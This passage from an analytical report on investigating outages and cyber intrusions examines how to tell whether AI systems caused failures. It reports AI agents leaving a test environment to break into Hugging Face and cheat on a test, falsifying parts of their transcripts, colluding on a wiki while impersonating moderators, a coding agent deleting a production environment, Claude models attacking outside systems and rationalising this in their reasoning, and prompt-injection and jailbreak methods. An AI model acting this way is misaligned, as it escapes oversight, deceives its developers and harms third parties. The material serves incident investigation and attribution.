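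Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026) says the FAA and L3Harris then tested the Texas and Arkansas devices at L3Harris's laboratory in Florida, with help from the FBI and the equipment makers Juniper and Cisco. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that by 17 November they had recreated what happened at El Dorado but still did not know the underlying cause. If engineers can reproduce a failure with ordinary equipment and settings, they do not need to assume an attacker to explain it, as was also the case after the 2003 blackout.

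The FAA could also compare the El Dorado device with 68 similar ones that L3Harris had installed elsewhere. The government said those had caused no problems, so the device alone was not enough to bring down the network, and something about El Dorado had to be different.

### Competing accounts of the same device

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had first tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, they again had trouble configuring it because the fibre line was flawed. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

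Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, put more of the blame on L3Harris the next day. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports that he told senators the device was misconfigured and had created a "loop of data". He called it the vendor's error but admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

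L3Harris (2026) had given a different explanation on 30 November. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said it had asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, to change the software.

Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), denied that its product had failed. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said in Burke (2026), *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that the device was a bridge between old circuits and newer networks, not a router. He said it had worked as L3Harris configured it, but with multicasting switched on, which sends the same message to many recipients and was not needed at this site. According to Burke (2026), *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE also said it was not the manufacturer that L3Harris had asked for new software. That seems to leave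 Cisco, which made the older routers and has refused to comment.

Each party had something to protect.

| Party | Explanation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy, 2 December | L3Harris misconfigured the device and monitored the network poorly | Answers for the FAA; wants $50 billion to modernise air traffic control |
| Bedford, 1 December | Bad installation on a flawed fibre line, which exposed a design flaw | Runs the agency that oversaw the work |
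| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible | Did the installation; has a contract worth $1.7 billion that could grow to $3.5 billion |
| HPE, 23 November and 1 December | The device worked as configured | Makes the device |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a device can work exactly as configured while the configuration is wrong, and an older router may then handle the resulting messages badly. Bedford said three elements had to combine at the same moment. If his account is right, the forced installation triggered the failure and the flood over the backup line amplified it, while the flawed fibre, the unneeded multicasting and the age of the equipment contributed. Poor monitoring did not make the network unstable, but it may well have prolonged the ground stop. CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system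 outage* reports that the company needed several hours to find the source.

The parties have opposing interests, so the points they agree on deserve more weight than any one party's account. They all accept that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network after a change to its equipment. L3Harris and HPE would both have gained if an intruder or a runaway AI system had been responsible, but neither suggested this.

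The inquiry was still far from independent. The FAA was investigating a failure that it might have prevented, and it was using a laboratory that belonged to the contractor under investigation. Marsh (2026), in *Sources dispute FAA’s account of oversight before nationwide ground stop*, reports disagreement about how closely the agency had supervised the work. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had failed to turn over its installation logs. The company replied that FAA officials had full access to the logs and had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements may be true if the officials could read the logs but did not have their own copies. Under the aviation rules described earlier, investigators would have taken custody of the logs, which would have reduced the dispute over access.

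On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight. His memo mentioned possible misrepresentations about testing before the installation, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The inspector general has handled a similar case, a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights. That outage turned out to have started with a router that a technician from Harris, one of L3Harris's predecessors, had misconfigured.

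### Testing Mullin's statements

Mullin said in the same interview that he believed AI was behind the outages, that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack, and that they were "all individually unrelated".

The testimony about the ground stop counts heavily against his contact's theory. If self-modifying programs had overwhelmed the network, the records should show automated changes to its software shortly before the failure. The testimony instead describes a technician installing a device at a remote radio site, on the second attempt. To exclude AI altogether, investigators would also need the configuration history, because a technician could have used an AI assistant to write the configuration and the flood would have looked the same. That would still be a much smaller role for AI than the one Mullin described.

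There was more support for the claim about a cyberattack, but not for the figure of 98%. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials said on the first night that they saw no indication of an attack. This was a reasonable description of what they had found by then, though they could hardly have searched much of the network. Mullin gave no basis for the percentage and did not say which systems anyone had checked, whereas the Spanish government's committee limited its finding to the companies it had examined. As in Spain, ruling out an attack would not have ruled out AI as a cause.

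The companies' denials also need careful reading. Microsoft attributed its outage to an undetected bug introduced in July, increased traffic and reduced server capacity, and said that neither a cyber incident nor AI agents were involved. This explanation doesn't settle whether an AI tool helped write the July code, but the code's version history should. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. His doubts are a good reason to ask for the records, but not evidence of what the records contain.

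Mullin's claims that AI was responsible and that the outages were unrelated could both be true if AI made many separate failures more likely without directly causing any of them. The reports about rushed security patches describe something like this.

### When AI finds the flaw and people break the system

AI models can now find security flaws in software very quickly, and attackers have similar models, so organisations are rushing to install fixes. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

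Stanciuc also relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, told members of Congress that such fixes had caused the week's outages. The newspaper cited three unnamed people familiar with the private talks. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, separately linked botched patches to the banks' problems and to the failure of an internal NSA communications system. The two accounts may not be independent, because Warner's office could have heard the same briefings.

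Chase's own explanation was a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a release that the bank had rolled out earlier that Monday. For AI to have caused this outage by way of a patch, several things must be true:

- The Monday release broke the system.
- The part of the release that broke it was a security fix.
- The fix was for a flaw that an AI model had found.
- Without the model, the bank would not have installed that fix on that day.

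The FBI official's account supports the first. The others depend on what people reportedly said in private, and someone with access to the bank's change records could confirm or refute them in an afternoon. If all four are true, the model's discovery was a but-for cause of the outage, and it would also count as a cause under the other tests. Announcing that "AI caused it" would still be misleading, because many people would take this to mean that an AI system had malfunctioned or attacked the bank. In fact, people would have decided how quickly to install the fix and how much to test it.

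Even if a person found the flaw that the faulty fix was meant to repair, AI might have contributed to the outage, because staff with eight times as many fixes to install have less time to test each one. Suppose a bank used to install 170 fixes a month and now installs 1,400, that AI caused the whole increase, and that every fix is equally likely to cause an outage. The extra 1,230 fixes would then account for about 88% of the outages caused by fixes. The share would be higher if haste made each fix riskier, and lower if some of the increase had other causes. This calculation can support a claim about outages in general, but it can't establish whether a fix broke Chase's system or, if one did, which one.

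The experts Forlini interviewed disagree, mostly about responsibility. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls the outages a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch may affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the outages worth accepting and compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. His comparison also matters for causation, because a but-for test compares what happened with an alternative. If the bank had left the flaw open, an attacker might have caused a worse outage later. An investigator should specify whether the alternative is no patch, a later patch or a better-tested one.

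### Whether a cluster is a cluster

Much of the suspicion about AI came from the timing, since so many failures in one week seemed to need a common explanation. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages. Downdetector received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

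The two figures measure different things. Six million reports show that many people noticed a problem, as happens when widely used services fail, but not how many separate failures there were. That Monday, for example, customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays with transactions involving Chase, so the apparent trouble at four banks may have been one failure.

An investigator testing for a cluster of failures should define "major" in advance, count the major failures, and compare the count with what chance would produce. If major outages are independent and average five every 30 days, the Poisson distribution gives a 27% chance of three or fewer in any 30 days, so a count of three is slightly low but unremarkable. If something had doubled the underlying rate to ten, that chance would be only about 1%. A count of three is therefore fairly good evidence against a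 large general rise in major outages that month, though a small rise could easily go undetected.

Even if all three outages fell in the same week, this would not be very surprising. At the usual rate, about one week in nine would have three or more. People also choose which week to discuss after seeing the outages, and they would have about six such weeks a year to choose from.

The calculation would probably miss the failure of a classified NSA network, because Downdetector relies on reports from the public. It also can't rule out a shared cause, since two outages could come from the same faulty update even in a quiet month. To find a link, investigators would compare the failed systems' suppliers, software versions and recent changes. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the November incidents had very little in common.

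### Amazon's coding agent

In the November cases, nobody has produced evidence that an AI system took the action that caused the failure. Amazon accepted that an AI tool was involved in an earlier outage at its cloud business but denied that AI was the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

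Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because an engineer had given the tool broader permissions than intended. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. The company also said the interruption affected only a service for viewing cloud costs, in one region of mainland China.

On these facts, both the agent's choice and the engineer's permissions were but-for causes. The agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon's claim that a person could have made the same mistake is only about what is possible. To judge whether the use of an AI agent mattered, investigators need to estimate what an engineer with the same permissions and task would probably have done.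 If most engineers would have made a small correction, the agent's involvement was not a coincidence.

Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service, so it had an interest in blaming permissions, though permissions were also easier to fix. An outside investigator would want the agent's transcript, the instructions it received, the permissions it had at the time, and any record of a person approving the deletion.

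### The first days of an inquiry

Investigators should start by listing the remaining possible explanations and the records that could rule out each one. For a communications failure, the list might look like this.

| Explanation | Record that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Equipment broke | Laboratory tests in which the original unit works normally with its original settings |
| A person made a faulty change | A complete change history with no human change that could have produced the failure |
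| An intruder acted | Complete access logs, stored where an intruder could not alter them, that account for every command |
| An AI system made the change or sent the command | Records tracing each relevant command to a person or a fixed rule that acted without an AI system's advice |
| An AI tool wrote the faulty code or configuration | Version history and tool records showing how someone wrote the faulty lines |
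| Staff rushed a fix for a flaw that AI had found | The contents of the release and the origin of each security report behind it |
| Several outages had one cause | Lists of suppliers, versions and updates with nothing relevant in common |

It makes sense to check recent changes first, because most of the organisations affected in November blamed upgrades that had gone wrong. But the search should go back further than the previous day, since Microsoft's bug had been in place since July. Investigators should preserve the other records in the table at the same time, so that they don't lose evidence for other explanations if an early one seems convincing. More than one explanation may be right. For example, an AI tool could have written the configuration that a technician then installed badly.

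Officials can safely describe what has failed, what engineers have done about it and what nobody knows yet. The FAA did this well in its first statement on 13 November, which reported communication problems at several centres and said that technicians were investigating. Duffy was more specific the next day, saying that the cause was either contractor error or faulty equipment. This left out a combination of the two and the flawed fibre line that Bedford described later.

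Early on, officials can safely say about a possible cyberattack, "We have found no sign of an intruder in the systems we have examined so far," and then list those systems. About AI, they can say, "We do not yet know whether an AI system was involved, and we are checking who or what made the most recent changes." If they have ruled out only AI agents, they should say that rather than deny that AI played any role. They should give a percentage only if they can explain how they reached it, and they should pass an unnamed contact's theory to the investigators before repeating it on television.

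## Telling whether an intruder was an AI agent, and whose

Investigators who find signs of an intruder still have to establish whether a person or an AI agent was issuing the commands. If it was an agent, they also have to establish whose it was, which may mean who trained the model, who ran it, or who gave it the task. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, was running them and had set their task, but nobody there had told them to attack another company.

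### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) sets out an influential three-level model of cyber attribution. At the tactical level, which is technical, investigators work out how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, they ask what sort of operation it was, including how much preparation it took and how well the intruder knew the target. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why.

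Suppose an intruder opens circuit breakers at a substation. Technical evidence might show that the commands came through a contractor's account from a rented server. If the intruder had spent months in the network and knew the substation's layout, investigators might conclude at the operational level that a well-funded team was responsible. Server logs will rarely settle the strategic question of which government paid the team and what it wanted. Rid and Buchanan regard attribution as a matter of degree and say it improves with time, skill and access to evidence.

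AI agents make attribution harder at the operational and strategic levels. Patience and a wide range of technical skills used to suggest a large team, but one person with a capable model may now have both. Investigators at the strategic level also assume that somebody wanted the attack, but nobody wanted the one at Hugging Face.

Investigators draw on several kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness:

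- Infrastructure, such as servers, web domains and accounts. Anyone can rent these, or steal them.
- Tools, such as malware. Groups share code, and it leaks.
- Timing. An intruder who stops for lunch in one time zone may live there, but an agent has no working hours.
- Mistakes, such as logging in once from a home connection. These are often the most revealing evidence, though a careful attacker can stage one.
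- Intelligence, such as intercepted messages. It can be decisive, but agencies seldom publish it, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

### The forged header of 2018

Attackers sometimes plant false flags, which are clues meant to incriminate someone else. On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and the ticketing website at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had found that it resembled tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

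Somebody had copied the most persuasive clue, the malware's Rich header, from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. A Rich header is a record of how a program was built, which Microsoft's development tools leave inside the program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky discovered the copying by comparing the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated a development tool from the 1990s, but the program contained text that only a much later version would have added.

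That exposed the forgery but did not identify who was behind it. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, traced the attackers' infrastructure to a web domain that hackers had used against American election boards in 2016. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic attack and others, including attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

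A forger can copy a header in minutes, but links between servers that somebody has used for years are much harder to fake. Investigators of AI agents also have to separate evidence that is easy to fake from evidence that is hard to fake, because much of what identifies an agent is text, which is very easy to copy.

### What Hugging Face could tell from its own side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to support this. The intruder had worked through many short-lived machines, and its software looked like a framework for security-research agents.

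Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read the events, and said this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running the model on its own machines also avoided sending stolen passwords to an outside provider. A utility or telecoms company would be wise to have such a model ready before an incident.

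The company did not know which model the intruder was using. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including one it had not released, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the agents had left their test environment to look for ways to cheat on the test. Investigators should therefore always allow for an explanation that nobody has thought of.

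Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs it retrieved from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs. Without the outside machine's logs, it would have had only the traces the agents left on its own systems, which is all that most victims will have.

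OpenAI's records answered questions that these logs could not.

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| What did the intruder do at Hugging Face? | Known in detail | Known in detail, from the other end |
| Was it an AI agent? | Very probably | Yes |
| How many agents took part? | Unknown | About 700 |
| Which model? | Unknown | Mainly an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role |
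| Was a person directing it? | No sign of one | No |
| What was it after? | Test solutions, by inference | A way to cheat on the test, from the agents' written reasoning |

The figure of 700 comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an evaluation group. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", as though there had been only one. Hundreds of agents that share passwords and techniques can look like a single intruder from outside, and investigators who assume there is only one may stop looking after shutting it out.

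The two models would also have been hard to tell apart from outside, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated a technique the research model's agents had already used. Hugging Face's inference about the agents' motive was close. Like Hugging Face, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as looking for solutions, but METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

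The developer's records were also flawed. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of what they did, though only on a small scale. A victim's logs are a useful check on this, because altering a transcript does not change the records on the attacked server. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and said these agents were often unreliable.

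METR's access was limited too. OpenAI set the scope of the review and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, complained that such groups have access only at the company's discretion (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

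These limits cast little doubt on the main finding, because OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid making it. There is more reason to doubt claims that make the incident look less serious, such as OpenAI's statement that the agents had limited access to other companies' accounts.

### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI did not realise from Hugging Face's announcement that its own agents had carried out the intrusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. If anyone had asked OpenAI that day whether its models were involved, it might honestly have said that it knew of no connection.

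Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents inside the company's own research systems. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The discovery was therefore partly luck, and if the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to link them to the attack.

While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found an account at a third company where the agents had been storing files. Some of the files held Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two because the intruder had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange, which OpenAI described in an August talk, as the moment when the company realised what had happened.

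The shared credentials were a good lead but not proof, because the agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet, where two unrelated intruders could find the same password. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found two further matches, the same storage account at the third company and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers.

The server's name alone might have been a planted clue, or a sign that the same attacker had also broken into OpenAI. The name and the matching records at both companies are much stronger evidence together, because to fake them someone would have had to plant matching entries at both companies before either knew that the other was looking. Such a comparison is even more convincing if each company writes down its list of accounts, addresses and times before seeing the other's.

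### When the provider sees the intrusion first

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before the AI's developer did. In mid-September 2025, by contrast, Anthropic detected a campaign before the victims did, when it saw suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

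An AI provider can see connections between attacks that no single victim can. Anthropic could see the same operators instructing Claude to attack all the targets, each of which would have found, at most, an intruder in its own network. Anthropic could also see when people stepped in, and it estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

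That percentage may be too high, because Anthropic sees only the operators' use of Claude, not any work they did by hand or with another company's model. A provider may also be unable to tell from a transcript whether an attack succeeded. Claude sometimes invented credentials or reported public information as a secret it had extracted, so investigators need the victims' logs to find out what the intruder took.

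Anthropic also stated with "high confidence" that the operators were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its announcement does not give the evidence for this. Records of Claude's actions can show in detail how an attack proceeded, but not who employed the operators. To establish that, Anthropic would have needed account details, links to known infrastructure or help from an intelligence agency.

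In other cases the victim may never notice the intrusion. In 2026 Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations that had not noticed, and Anthropic found the intrusions by searching its own transcripts. A utility that finds no intruder in its logs therefore has only moderate evidence that no agent was there.

### Speed, volume and style

Speed does not reliably distinguish an AI agent from a person using a script, though people often take it as a sign of an agent. At its peak, the 2025 campaign made thousands of requests to Claude, often several a second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic at first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) But an ordinary script is faster still, and a person can prepare one in advance. An agent may also be slow because it is waiting for a tool or has been told to pause between commands.

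The average rate of actions can mislead too. The 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face case took about four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds, and a few people working in shifts could keep that up. The time between an unexpected result and a suitable response is more informative. If a command fails with an unusual error, a new command that deals with that error follows two seconds later, and this happens fifty times in a night, the commands probably came from neither a person nor a simple script.

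A high volume of requests is weaker evidence of an AI agent, because a program that scans networks for weaknesses can send 17,000 requests in a few minutes without any AI. Someone who wants to be mistaken for an agent can run such a program. It matters more whether the actions differ from one another in ways that fit what the intruder had just learned. An agent that damages infrastructure may also send very few requests, since a single command can be enough to open a breaker or delete a network's configuration.

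An agent's style includes the way it writes code, names files and tests its commands. Many retries after failure would fit an agent that does not tire, but also a persistent beginner. Login attempts with plausible but non-existent usernames might come from a language model that invented them or from a person guessing.

Style is also easy to imitate. Many human attackers now have a model write their code, so code that looks machine-written does not show that an agent decided to run it. A person can also tell an agent to write like a known hacking group, which makes a false flag like the one in 2018 easier to produce.

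### Posts signed "OpenAI"

Sometimes an agent states whose it is. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, 4 September 2026) analyzes about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The posters shared answers to timed research tasks, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

A name like that is poor evidence by itself. Anyone can choose it, and the same posters had also impersonated the wiki's moderators. Even an honest agent may be wrong about its maker, because models learn partly from text that other models wrote. An early version of DeepSeek's V3, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Many agents have no reason to identify themselves.

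The timing of visits to the wiki gave the researchers better evidence. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared there on 21 June, and the posting stopped the next day, after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably found its agents and intervened. If OpenAI staff had visited only because they had heard that someone was using the company's name, it would be odd for the posts to stop. The researchers could not confirm their conclusion because they had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's records.

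OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own after Reuters reported the story. Its statement of 5 September, reproduced in Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), referred to an incident in which "our agents wrote to several internet sites".

Volunteers then searched other websites for similar activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, but that the activity on most of the new sites had not been traced to any company. According to Reuters, the searchers looked for the same text and usernames as on the German wiki, and for posts about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Some also traced posts to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI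 sometimes uses.

Matching text is a good way to link posts, but it identifies a company only if one of the posts already has a confirmed author. Matches are stronger evidence in older posts, because since 4 September anyone has been able to download the wiki data and copy phrases from it. The Azure addresses add little evidence because many organisations rent computers there.

### Leftover prompts and account records

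The best evidence outside a provider's own systems is often logs that the attacker forgot to delete. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes logs that security researchers at OALABS obtained from the owner of a hacked server. The attacker had installed and run Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server, so the owner could save complete session logs, including the attacker's prompts, the tools used and the models' reasoning.

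The logs covered break-ins at 14 companies. According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, they showed a novice giving vague instructions while the agents did most of the work, and they revealed the attacker's identity and location in Addis Ababa. One careless mistake thus made it possible to answer questions at all three of Rid and Buchanan's levels. Such mistakes do not seem rare. Axios' *Exclusive: Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied a collection of prompt histories that hackers had exposed by accident.

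A session log is a text file, so a person could forge one and leave it for investigators to find. Investigators can check the log for details that a forger would not know. If it contains an error message with a serial number that the victim's server generated at the logged time, whoever wrote the log must have had access to the server's replies. An intruder who was in the network could still have altered the prompts afterwards, but a matching copy from the AI provider would rule out most such tampering. If the agent ran on the attacker's own computer, there may be no log that investigators can reach.

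AI providers' account records can link a command to a particular model and customer. They may include payment details, internet addresses and every prompt. But an attacker can use a stolen account, or buy access through a reseller under a false name. A person can also type a command and ask the agent to run it unchanged, so a manual attack appears in the records as the agent's work. Investigators should therefore read the records leading up to each important command to see whether the agent chose it or the user dictated it.

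Users also lie in their prompts. The operators in the 2025 campaign told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Russian-speaking criminals who attacked seven companies told the coding agent Cursor much the same, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026). A prompt that describes an authorised test shows only that the user claimed there was one, but investigators can ask the target whether it ordered the test.

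Account records may be missing even when a commercial model was responsible, if the customer had one of the no-storage agreements mentioned earlier. A search of customer accounts would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were part of an internal experiment. Investigators should therefore ask an AI company about its training runs and tests as well as its customers.

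### When no provider holds the logs

If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, there is no provider to ask. Investigators can still send the large AI companies the intruder's commands, addresses and times. If all of them search thoroughly and find nothing, it becomes more likely that the intruder was a private model or a person with good scripts. The searches must be thorough because a company can fail to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did on 17 July.

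Next, investigators can look for the computer that ran the model. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, which many attackers would have to rent, and rental companies keep billing and connection records. The agent also has to reach its target, often through hacked or rented servers like the one OALABS's contact owned. If police seize the computer that ran the model, they can compare the hash of the weights on its disk with the hashes of published models, and any session logs may still be there.

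If only some of the agent's writing survives, investigators may be able to work out which model produced it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, based on the preceding text. If the candidate models have open weights, investigators can, without anyone's permission, download them, feed each one the surviving text, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the words that actually followed. The model that wrote the text should usually score well.

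The method works best when the passage is long and the prompt has survived. Without the prompt, the model that wrote the text may score badly because it was following instructions that the investigators do not have. The operator may also have trained the model further, which changes its probabilities. Some candidate will score highest even if the right model is not on the list. Investigators can check how often the comparison picks the wrong model by running it on text from known models, including some left off the list.

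Correctly identifying the model does not identify its user, because thousands of people may have downloaded it. The country where a company trained the model is also weak evidence of who used it. Hugging Face, an American company, investigated the intrusion into its systems with a Chinese model, and the group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used an American one. Even so, Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents at Hugging Face had run on a Chinese company's model.

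To identify the person who ran the model, investigators have to rely on older kinds of evidence: rented servers, reused accounts, the operator's mistakes and intelligence reporting. If the operator was careful, investigators may never learn who it was, or even whether an agent was involved. They may still be able to establish which commands opened a substation's breakers and how the intruder got in, and the utility can close that route without knowing who was responsible.

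## Finding out what the AI system did and why

Once investigators have traced a harmful command to an AI system, they need to know why the system issued it, because the reason determines what needs fixing. If an agent shut down a substation after reading a false maintenance notice, the utility can correct the notice and find out who wrote it. If the agent would have shut down the substation even after reading a correct notice, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions, and other utilities that use the model need a warning.

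### Three groups of reasons

A good starting point is Ezell and colleagues' distinction, described earlier, between system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors include the scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. The paper sorts cognitive errors by whether the agent failed to observe something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out its choice badly. These labels describe behaviour an outsider can see and don't assume a human-like mind.

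The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, the flaw behind the earlier example of hidden instructions in an email to Copilot. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch either the incoming instructions or the outgoing private data. The contextual factor was the attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as an outsider's and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the first error but would do little to prevent the second. To determine which error occurred, investigators would need Copilot's activity log, a time-stamped record of what each part of the system received, produced and did.

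### Four incidents and a search that missed one

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, is an unusually detailed attempt to explain why agents acted as they did. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the player breaks into a target machine to retrieve secret information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

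| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system near its target's network address | Simulated, then real, at which point it stopped |
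| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine after trying and failing to abandon its task | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. A transcript is an ordered record of a model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August only because they were assembling files for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January 2026.

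Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The new search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. An investigator who asks a developer whether its models were involved in a blackout should therefore also ask which transcripts the developer searched and how many planted or known examples the search found.

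### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, a week after it began investigating. It said the models had believed they were attacking parts of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. Anthropic also said the newest model involved had stopped once it recognised that a target was real, which the company found somewhat encouraging.

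In September the company withdrew its claim about what Claude believed, which it had inferred from Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A chain of thought may omit or misstate what drove the action, and in its own, Mythos 5 seemed to justify its actions more than weigh the evidence. At one point Mythos 5 remarked that the bot protection on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it acknowledged that publishing the package on the real registry would be wrong, then decided that the registry was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

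Anthropic measured the bias by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received from its tools, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% in the original run. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because the copies had not read the original prompt, which said there was no internet access. A model that trusts such a prompt has some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated. That reason is weaker for the later stages of the run, when the model was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

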